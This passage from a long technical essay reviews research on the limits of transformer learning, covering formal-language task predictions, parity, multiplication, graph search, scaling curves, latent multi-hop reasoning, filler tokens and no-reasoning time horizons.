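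In the second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine ways of encoding position. The third experiment tested five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on sizes up to 128, with written reasoning switched off.

The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory's prediction, "easy" or "hard", matched the outcome at the largest size. The sensitivity theory covers only some of the tasks. The last row gives the baseline score from calling every task hard.

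| Theory | Same size as in training (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that "hard" predictions held up much better than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, "hard" was right in 34 of 40 cases and "easy" in 47 of 83. This is expected if learnability is the limiting factor, because an "easy" prediction doesn't mean that training will succeed. But part of the advantage comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard. For the pretrained models, predicting "hard" for every task does better than any of the seven theories.

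Of the theories, C-RASP best predicted what the networks learned, although it leaves out attention's ability to look things up by content. Because of this omission, it was wrong about two tasks in the first experiment, reading the symbol at a given position and looking up with one hop, which the small networks learned at every size. They learned two-hop look-ups only at size 8 and never learned three-hop ones. Every theory except C-RASP classes these longer look-ups as easy.

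Low sensitivity didn't guarantee success either. The networks failed to compute the parity of just two or three symbols when the question named their positions. When the positions were the same in every example and the network had to discover them, the task narrowly counted as easy, with at most one of the 25 runs succeeding at each size of 64 symbols or more.

On longer inputs, the result depended heavily on the positional encoding, and no encoding was best on every task. One-hop lookup worked in 5 of the 27 configurations, with encodings of relative distance. Sinusoidal encodings, the fixed wave patterns of the original transformer, worked for reading the symbol at a given position. For one kind of bracket nested to any depth, the only success came from a medium-sized network with no positional encoding and an extra token at the beginning, in one of five random starts. That network solved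 the task at all sizes up to 256, whereas the network with rotary encoding in the first experiment solved it only up to 64, even when trained on the longer strings. Someone who had tried only one encoding could easily have called this a limit of transformers. Removing the causal mask changed little.

### Parity with only 256 strings

Training failed on parity at much shorter lengths than the theories would suggest. With 8 symbols and 65,536 training examples, the five runs reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on their own training examples, where guessing gives 50%.

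There are only $2^8 = 256$ strings of 8 symbols, so a training set of this size contains each string about 256 times, and the test set contains the same strings. The network only had to memorize 256 answers, and it had about three million weights. Each run lasted 2,048 steps with 256 examples per step, so training presented every string about 2,000 times. A lack of expressivity can't explain this result. The theories that attributed parity's difficulty to hard attention or missing counting operations were therefore correct that parity is hard but wrong about why.

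Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to the real cause. That is plausible for long strings, but the theorem doesn't apply at 8 symbols, and Hahn and Rofin's networks did fit parity at 25 symbols in the runs that converged. The training recipe is an obvious alternative explanation. Every run used a constant step size of 0.001, without the gradual start common for transformers, and stopped after 2,048 steps. A small transformer failed under this recipe, but a longer run or a gentler start might well succeed, and either would be easy to test.

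### A look-up that needed more feedback

The small transformers also couldn't learn a task that sounds trivial, which Altabaa and colleagues call edge existence, when the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. The input lists the links of a graph, such as "48 to 22" and "79 to 55", and the model must say whether a particular link is on the list.

Altabaa and colleagues then gave the network feedback after every link on whether that link was the one in question. With this more frequent feedback, it solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, just below the threshold. One configuration trained on short lists also worked at size 256. They infer that the network had originally failed to learn the solution.

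The inference is probably right, but the experiment changed two things at once. It added feedback on each link, and it moved the question from the end of the list to the beginning, because that feedback only makes sense if the network already knows the question. The new order may be easier in itself. With the causal mask, a network that reads the question last can't compare each link with it along the way and has to find the right link in one search at the end. Training with the question first and no extra feedback would separate the two effects.

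### Pretrained models on the same tasks

The pretrained models solved edge existence without any special training. Apart from that, the only one of the 17 tasks they solved at size 128 was checking whether every symbol is a 1. They failed at majority and at reading the symbol at a given position, though networks with a tiny fraction as many weights had learned both.

The architecture can't be the reason, since the small networks are transformers too. Training matters, because nobody had trained the large models on these exact tasks, and the prompt contained only three worked examples. The format also differs, because a small network receives "position 87" as a single token and can learn which place it refers to, while a pretrained model has to number the symbols itself, in a prompt that also contains instructions and examples.

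With written reasoning at a medium setting, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one version of a task that combines three look-ups. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket result to their answer format, which required a list of all legal next symbols after every symbol of the string. In binary addition, between 3% and 25% of the answers, depending on the format, ran out of output tokens and counted as wrong, but excluding them wouldn't have changed any verdict. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

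### Multiplication and the missing middle digits

Multiplication is a more familiar case of weights that exist and that ordinary training doesn't find. To see what a network needs, write two numbers with the last digit first, as $a_0, a_1, \ldots$ and $b_0, b_1, \ldots$. The running sum for digit $k$ of the product adds all the products of digits that belong in that place, plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the place before:

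$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2·4 = 8, then 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, then 1·3 plus the carry of 1, which is 4. From right to left, the digits are 8, 0 and 4, so the product is 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits depend on nearly all the input, because they combine up to four products and a carry that depends on earlier products.

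In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on 80,800 multiplication problems. It first learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but it never learned the remaining four. Fewer than 1% of its complete answers were right. A network with 12 layers and 8 heads did no better. When the researchers changed one input digit at a time, some changes that should have affected the middle digits of the answer had no effect on them.

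Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a point where no small step reduces the error although a much better solution exists elsewhere. The remainder in the formula may explain why training gets stuck there. If a network adds up three of the four products correctly and misses the fourth, the last digit of its sum is nearly random, so getting three right barely improves its prediction. This resembles parity, where knowing seven of the eight symbols doesn't help predict the answer.

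Two changes to training solved the problem. In one, the training examples at first contained written intermediate steps, and eight tokens of them were removed in each pass through the data until none were left. The same two-layer network then answered all test problems correctly without writing any steps. In its first layer, each head attended to a pair of digits and stored their product at an earlier position, and the second layer collected the products it needed. In the other, Bai and colleagues used no written steps but added a second training target, which required two heads in the second layer to predict the running sum $\hat{c}_k$ at each digit of the answer. The network then reached 99% accuracy.

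Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and the model failed because training did not find the solution. The claim that scaling does not help has weaker support. It rests on a comparison between 2-layer and 12-layer models, both trained from scratch on the same data. But Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters whose accuracy levelled off at 95%, compared with 1% for the models trained from scratch. The larger model had other advantages besides its size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

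Wei (March 2026) goes further in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, and argues that the long-range links come from the way people lay out the digits. Wei works with binary numbers and puts the product $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid. Values then move diagonally, one cell per step, into the first column, where the sums form and the carries travel from cell to cell, so every step involves only neighbouring cells. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the four products are all 1, and the sums in the first column are 1, 2 and 1. After carrying, this gives 1001, which is 9.

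Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. With 321 parameters, it solved every test problem, including those with 4,096 bits.

The layout alone doesn't explain the success. When Wei gave the same grid to transformers and to Mamba, another kind of network, they learned the single steps perfectly but fell to 0% on numbers longer than those in training. The automaton also repeats its rule for about as many steps as the numbers have bits, 4,106 in the longest case, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also had considerable help, because the grid already contains all the products, leaving only the adding, and training showed the network the correct next state of the grid after every step. Wei accepts that the layout and the architecture can't be separated, and argues that the two together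 determine whether the long-range links exist. The result is best taken as evidence that repeating a local rule suits multiplication, which is a point about architecture. A transformer that reads digits in a row still needs the long-range links.

### Searching a network of links

Reasoning often means choosing a next step when only some of the options lead to the goal. A simple model of this is a graph of points joined by one-way links, where the task is to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task with a practically unlimited supply of fresh examples.

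The choice of training examples mattered. In graphs drawn at random, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a transformer trained on them did badly when the goal was farther away. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced training set in which all distances were equally common and simple tricks didn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on this set was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

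They also worked out how the network did this. For each point, it stores the set of points reachable from there. In each layer, it can add to that set the points reachable from a point already in it, so the distance covered can double. This is the same kind of shortcut as combining shuffles in pairs.

For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with 8 layers on 236 million examples, each from a different random start. The share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't help. On graphs of 31 points, larger networks reached a plateau of mediocre performance sooner, but size made no visible difference to how long they then took to reach the solution.

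Having the network write out its search helped only partly. It had to produce the next step of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then goes back to try another. A three-layer network learned this at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty on larger graphs. On graphs with 35 points, larger networks needed fewer examples but used more computation in total, because each example required much more computation.

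Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Their networks were tiny, with vectors of 16 numbers in the main experiments, and they compared network sizes on only one modest graph size per task. They concede that much larger models might acquire the ability, and suggest trying curriculum learning (starting with easy examples and moving to harder ones) or looped transformers.

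Later work supports the view that the training signal is a large part of the problem. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied star-shaped graphs, where several arms lead away from a central point and the network has to write out the arm that ends in a given target. The only real decision is which arm to take at the first step. In ordinary training, the network is given the correct earlier points of the arm when it predicts the next one, so every later step is a look-up. Nearly all the feedback therefore trains the look-up, and only one token per example trains the search. Transformers trained this way did no better than picking an arm at random, even on a graph of nine points. Other researchers had taken this failure as a flaw in next-token prediction itself.

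Frydenlund made the task learnable without changing the basic architecture. One method hid or replaced some of the earlier points of the arm during training, so the network had to trace the path over two or three links, an easier problem that leads up to the full one. Another trained the network to rank all the coming points instead of predicting only the next. Listing the links of each arm in order also worked, so the causal mask accounts for some of the difficulty when the order is random. All of these methods got worse as the arms became longer or more numerous, which agrees with Saparov and colleagues' result on size.

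There are now also proofs that training can succeed. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, showed in November that a transformer with two layers can carry out a depth-first search by writing out its steps. The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, and the second finds a link from the current point to one not yet visited. For a graph of $N$ points, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the number of bits needs to grow only in proportion to $N \log N$, whereas a single layer would need $N^2$. A deeper network with $k$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps before it chooses, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten.

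Ma and Sojoudi also prove that an idealized form of gradient descent finds the two-layer solution from suitable written searches, and that the trained model works on graphs it has never seen. However, they keep the first layer fixed, so training has to find only part of the solution. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning on trees. After training only on trees of depth one, success falls exponentially with depth, but a second stage on trees of depth two teaches the missing part of the search and carries over to deeper trees. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified looped transformer can decide whether one point is reachable from another in a number of loops that grows like $\log n$. This result is about expressivity and doesn't establish whether training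 finds such weights.

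## Measuring what more parameters and data change

The networks in most of those training experiments were tiny, so larger ones might have succeeded. To find out, you need a family of models that share a design, a training text and a training procedure and differ only in the number of parameters. Pythia, an open family that starts at 70 million parameters, comes close to this. Successive commercial models don't form such a family, since they differ in more than size. To measure the effect of data, you keep the size fixed and vary the amount of text.

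You then ask every model the same questions and plot normalized accuracy against the number of parameters on a log scale. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, the failure is at least partly due to scale. If it levels off well short of 100%, the most likely cause is the data or the design. Curves can also fall, or fall and then rise again, but a flat line near chance is the hardest to interpret.

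### Flat lines

A model can get better at every step of a task while its score barely moves, because in tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi one wrong step can spoil the whole answer. On a task of ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right half the time scores 0.1%, and one that gets each step right 70% of the time scores 2.8%. Both scores would look close to zero on a plot. Scoring the steps separately, or recording the probability that the model gives to the right answer, shows the progress earlier.

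Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion. Accuracy on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, an exam with four options per question, stayed between 19.2% and 20.4%, even though the largest OPT model has 240 times as many parameters as the smallest. Over the same range, accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that scaling these families beyond one or two billion parameters improves performance on knowledge-heavy tasks only slightly, and takes the similar results in both families as a sign that the architecture is the cause.

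Normalized accuracy is about -7% at every size, which corresponds to a raw accuracy of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This could happen if all the models chose the same letter every time and that letter was right for a fifth of the questions. Counting how often each model chose each letter would show whether this happened.

Marín also found that the models' loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, and reads this as growing confidence in wrong answers. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer, so a typical $p$ rose from about 4.5% to about 12%. Spreading the probability evenly over the four letters would give a loss of 1.39. The larger models were therefore moving towards an even guess, perhaps because they had learned to answer with one of the four letters. This is some progress, but accuracy doesn't measure it.

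In a further experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before Marín changed anything. Every MMLU score in that experiment is a multiple of one sixteenth, so it probably used only 16 questions, and the scores are weak evidence either way. Marín's tests date from January 2024 and cover two similar model families, and the conclusion describes the results as "scaling limitations in specific implementations, not paradigm failures". That conclusion is right, because transformers with far more parameters and better training have since learned to do research mathematics, so whatever held OPT at 20% was not a limit of the architecture.

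### Curves that fall

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks where this happens, selected eleven, using models with up to 280 billion parameters. In one, called Hindsight Neglect, the prompt describes several bets in which sensible choices paid off and foolish ones lost money. The last bet is foolish but wins, and the model has to say whether taking it was right. A model that follows the pattern in the examples judges by the outcome and gets it wrong.

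On this task accuracy fell with size until GPT-4, which OpenAI said reversed the trend. The prize's own paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), doubts that GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors, which is a fair objection to any comparison of commercial models. Google's PaLM family provided a cleaner test, with models of up to 540 billion parameters and five times the training compute of those tested for the prize. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell up to some model size and then rose. It suggests that each of these six tasks contains an easier distractor task. Small models can do neither, medium ones do the distractor, and only large ones ignore it and do what the question asks.

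A problem can remain even when performance follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* reports that on three of those tasks, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the smallest. On another, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, performance first improved with size and then declined.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 problems out of 1,485 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, by 66.1% to 41.5%. Because these problems were selected for that result, some of the gap would appear even if the differences were noise. As the title indicates, the order also depends on how long the models' answers may be, so the reversal looks more like an effect of the prompt than of size.

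### Two facts in one pass

Latent two-hop reasoning is the best-studied failure that scale may or may not fix. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the first hop leads from the song to Stevie Wonder, whom researchers call the bridge entity, and the second leads from him to his mother, Lula. A model has little trouble if it is allowed to write "the singer is Stevie Wonder" first. It is less clear whether it can do both look-ups inside the network and give the name straight away.

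Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote 45,595 prompts of this kind. For the first hop, they took the vector $x_l$ that the network had built after layer $l$ at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", and treated it as if it were the network's final output:

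$$\text{recall}_l = \log\, \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x_l)\, W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into scores for every token, and the subscript selects the first token of the bridge entity's name. Reading the middle layers this way is called the logit lens. If the recall score is higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for "the singer of 'Thriller'", the network has probably identified the singer. In the best layer, the score was higher in this way for 71% of the prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

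For the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged $x_l$ in the direction that raises the recall score, and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to its answer for the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases in the smallest model, 65% in the middle one and 61% in the largest. Unlike the first hop, then, the second did not get stronger with size. They wrote that this might indicate "a fundamental limitation in today's architecture or pretraining".

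The study measured internal signals, not whether the models' answers were correct, and its method could only detect a second hop that draws on one vector in one layer. The paper acknowledges that its result may be a lower bound. The models also spanned only a tenfold range of sizes, which is narrow for a scaling curve.

Accuracy on two-hop questions is hard to measure because a model can answer correctly without making either hop. Asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it may answer "Lula" because the two words occur together on some web page, or because that is the most common answer to that kind of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) filtered out such shortcuts and tested 41 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 8.4%, and GPT-4o scored 7.6%. Within each family, the larger models answered more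 questions correctly, but not many more.

### Newly taught facts

To exclude shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these chains. For 450 chains, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

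On those 243, all four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

The order of the layers doesn't seem to explain the failure. If the network stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 but only identifies Hay as Russ's spouse in layer 20, the birthplace comes too early to be used. But facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, which should give an accuracy near 50%, not zero. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, and this didn't help. Neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the network for identifying the bridge entity in the middle layers.

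The models did succeed when both facts had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt, and when only one fact was new. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language, using a fact about Scala that it knew from pretraining. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so its score was roughly a third of the highest it could have reached. No shortcut can produce this result, because Nadia exists only in the experiment.

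This shows that a transformer of modest size can do both hops in one pass, so limited expressivity doesn't explain the failure with two new facts. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network learns one vector for "Hay" as an output, when it completes a sentence about Russ, and another for "Hay" as an input, when it reads a question about Hay. They think the vector learned for one use doesn't work for the other.

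### What pretraining has to contain

Two studies from 2026 trained small transformers from scratch, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the networks had seen and in what form. One of them, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained an eight-layer network on facts about invented symbols. The network saw every fact on its own, but the two-hop questions it was trained on used only some of those facts. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the group used in those training questions, even if the first did not. When the second fact came from outside that group, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training went on.

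Zhang and colleagues traced this to a division of labour between layers. When a question needs a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second. The upper layers have not learned to do this for facts that appeared in training only on their own, because the network stores those facts only in its lower layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same weights for both halves, running four layers twice, the network succeeded on all the combinations.

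In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on ordinary language and biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of these people, the pretraining data also contained text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then trained the models further on questions about three quarters of this group. With the best mixture of formats, the models correctly answered 76% of the two-hop questions about the remaining quarter. For people outside the group, they answered 1% to 2% correctly in each of nine formats, even where they recalled nearly all of the single facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at that level for everyone.

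The form of the combined text also mattered. Text that gave both the friend's name and birthday did not, on its own, help the models answer two-hop questions. Text that gave the birthday without naming the friend brought accuracy to 54%, and to 71% when Karmim and colleagues wrote it as structured data.

In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the score for people outside the group was 1% at 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. However, Llama 3 8B correctly answered a fifth of the questions about people like Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who had also never occurred in text that combined facts. Karmim and colleagues' claim that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal" is therefore too strong. The difference probably lies in the second fact. In their design, the friend of an outsider is also an outsider, so neither fact appeared in training text that combined facts.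 Scala, by contrast, appears in many kinds of sentences on the web. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that only the second fact needs to appear in such text.

If so, two-hop reasoning should improve with larger training sets, which usually cover more facts in more combinations. Neither study tested the effect of how often facts appeared in combination, only of whether they did.

### Three hops, and a prediction from 2023

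The largest models have surpassed these results. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published models' scores on questions that require linking real facts. A typical two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He linked unrelated facts so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers, and built the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

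| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. The scores for Claude and Gemini include help from filler tokens, which are meaningless text between the question and the answer (here, the numbers from 1 to 300). Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

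Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The intermediary service might have silently removed the reasoning from some responses, which would make the Gemini scores too high. He put the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%. The evidence against hidden reasoning is that the model did no better than chance on four-hop questions, which would be easy with such reasoning, and that he capped replies at 20 tokens. The unusual set-up might also have lowered the scores.

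These results bear on a January 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Leo Gao that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned it into two prediction-market questions, to be settled by 2026. The easier one was whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got this right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while both Claude models failed every time.

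So Gao was wrong about the first question. He was also wrong about the second, but more narrowly, because only one model succeeded and its prompt included twenty worked examples, which the market's rules may not have allowed. Subramani, who tested newer models later in the year, recalled no compelling evidence that any model before GPT-6 Astra could do what Gao had asked for.

### How meaningless text can help

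Early tests found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots, but newer ones found that filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, can help a model that isn't allowed to reason in words. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) confirmed the newer result on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and then examined what happens inside them. On one task, a chain of small equations such as "If ab=51; da=2ab-21; what is 3da-79?", filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were smaller. Dots, numbers and letters in order worked about equally well, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question had no effect.

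The logit lens showed intermediate results at the dots. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer, in the last layers. When it answered wrongly, both facts appeared but the sum did not.

To check that the model uses this content, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at 100 dots from one question into the run for another. The answer to the first question rose from about 96th to about 11th place in the model's ranking of next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

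Filler tokens, such as dots, give the network more positions to compute at but no more layers. What the model computes at a dot doesn't become a new input token, so information still has to pass up through the same layers, and the longest possible chain of dependent steps stays the same. If a model fails a two-hop question and then succeeds with filler, it can't have been short of layers. More likely it had trouble retrieving the facts reliably, and the extra positions gave it more attempts. Repeating the question several times works about as well as filler, which fits this explanation.

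### Minutes of human work

Two-hop questions are one narrow kind of task. A broader measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated it for answers without written reasoning, using 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) and 43 benchmarks. They fitted a curve of the form

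$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success drops. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days. An earlier study of software tasks by Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 182 days with written reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning. This suggests that single-pass performance improves more slowly than the performance of the whole system.

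The yearly doubling has a wide 95% interval, though, from 167 to 691 days, which includes the faster rate. Ward and colleagues used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 where they had no human times. The trend also reflects the combined effect of scale, data and better training, because the 14 models differ in all three.

GPT-6 Astra may have improved faster than the earlier trend. Subramani reports early signs of a 30-minute time horizon without written reasoning, ten times that of GPT-5.5. An increase of that size would take more than three years at the old pace. Subramani suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, and so wrote 24 new prompts, most of them chains of facts. Each prompt was run at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions to answer immediately.

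One set of prompts starts with an easy question and adds a link each time. The first asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named. Astra always got it right, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the prompt replaced "Belgrade" with "the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube", Astra scored 70% and Sol 0%. Replacing the Danube with the longest river through Ulm gave 62% and 4%, and replacing Ulm with Einstein's birthplace gave 20% and 0%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four to five hops if some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test is small and informal, but the gap between the models is too large to be luck, and memorized answers can't easily explain it.

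### Size or depth

GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on two-hop questions, but later models answer most of them correctly, so the difficulty was not a fundamental limit. The results that suggested otherwise, in which performance stayed flat as models grew, came from models of at most 70 billion parameters, and in one case under one billion. The cause of the later improvement is less clear because nobody has varied size alone among the largest models. More parameters, more text that combines facts, and better training could each account for part of the gain. Based on the evidence from Zhang and colleagues, the data probably matter a good deal.

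The number of layers needed to follow a chain of facts grows in proportion to the chain's length, because each look-up depends on the result of the one before. A network can work through a long series of cup shuffles in few layers by combining neighbouring pairs, since the table for a shuffle has only five entries. But the table for "mother of" has an entry for every person the model knows about, and combining it with "singer of" in advance would mean storing the answer for every song. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore only follow chains up to a certain length.

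Scale raises this maximum slowly. The number of parameters grows roughly as the number of layers times the square of the width, so doubling the layers and the width gives a model eight times as many parameters. Because it has only twice as many layers, it could handle chains only about twice as long.

It is unclear how close current models are to their maximum. When Greenblatt put all the necessary facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two or three hops and got over 75% on four, so it has enough layers for four look-ups in text. It has trouble when it must recall each fact from its weights, which seems to take more layers per hop or to fail more often.

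Either architecture or scale could explain Astra's results. Subramani suspects the looped layers that Astra reportedly has, because a loop gives the network another chance to fetch facts stored in the early layers. This would match the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues ran the same layers twice, and would mean that architecture rather than scale produced the latest jump. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the ability to the model's general intelligence. Jakub Pachocki has said that Astra's computation is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. If so, the number of layers alone cannot explain the jump, since GPT-4 could hardly do two hops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a standard way to measure how much unwritten step-by-step reasoning a design allows, which would at least make such statements comparable.

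Separating the effects of size and depth would require training two sets of models on the same text, one with a fixed number of layers and increasing width, the other with a fixed number of parameters and increasing depth. If the number of reasoning hops a model can do latently rises when only width increases, the limit at present sizes comes from scale. If it rises only with depth, the limit comes from the number of layers. The experiment would be expensive because every model would need more than 8 billion parameters, the size at which *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found latent two-hop reasoning only just emerging after training on a trillion tokens.

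## Changing one part of the architecture and keeping the rest fixed

Separating size from depth is one use of a more general method, which is to train two models that differ in only one component. If only one of them fails at a task, that component is responsible, at least for models of that size trained on that text. The method takes a lot of compute, because each comparison needs at least two training runs. It also goes wrong easily, because a model's score depends on many choices besides its design.

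### What has to match

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and its best value differs between designs. Researchers who propose a new component may tune the rate for their own model but copy the old model's rate from an earlier publication. The old design then loses partly because its steps were too large or too small, but the result looks like a finding about architecture. Comparisons of optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes, have had a similar problem. Developers of new optimizers had reported needing 29% to 50% less training than with the standard one, AdamW. When Kaiyue Wen and colleagues compared one family of them with a well-tuned AdamW, the saving was at most 9%.

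The two models must have the same total number of parameters, divided the same way between their parts, since a larger feed-forward part can store more facts regardless of the attention design. They should also be trained on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer. Even then, their scores can differ by chance. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* reports that retraining a model of 1.3 billion parameters with different random starting weights or reshuffled text can change its benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points.

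When all this is matched, small models with very different designs predict ordinary text very similarly. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, 2025) trained a transformer and two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, six times each. All 18 models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and were trained on the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93. Differences between designs are therefore easier to find in particular skills than in average next-word prediction.

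### Canon layers and 64 training runs

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, December 2025) reports 64 training runs that follow these rules. The models have 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on one or two trillion tokens of the same web text. Sixteen runs compare the standard transformer design of Meta's Llama models with a version that adds what Allen-Zhu calls Canon layers. The other 48 compare designs without ordinary attention.

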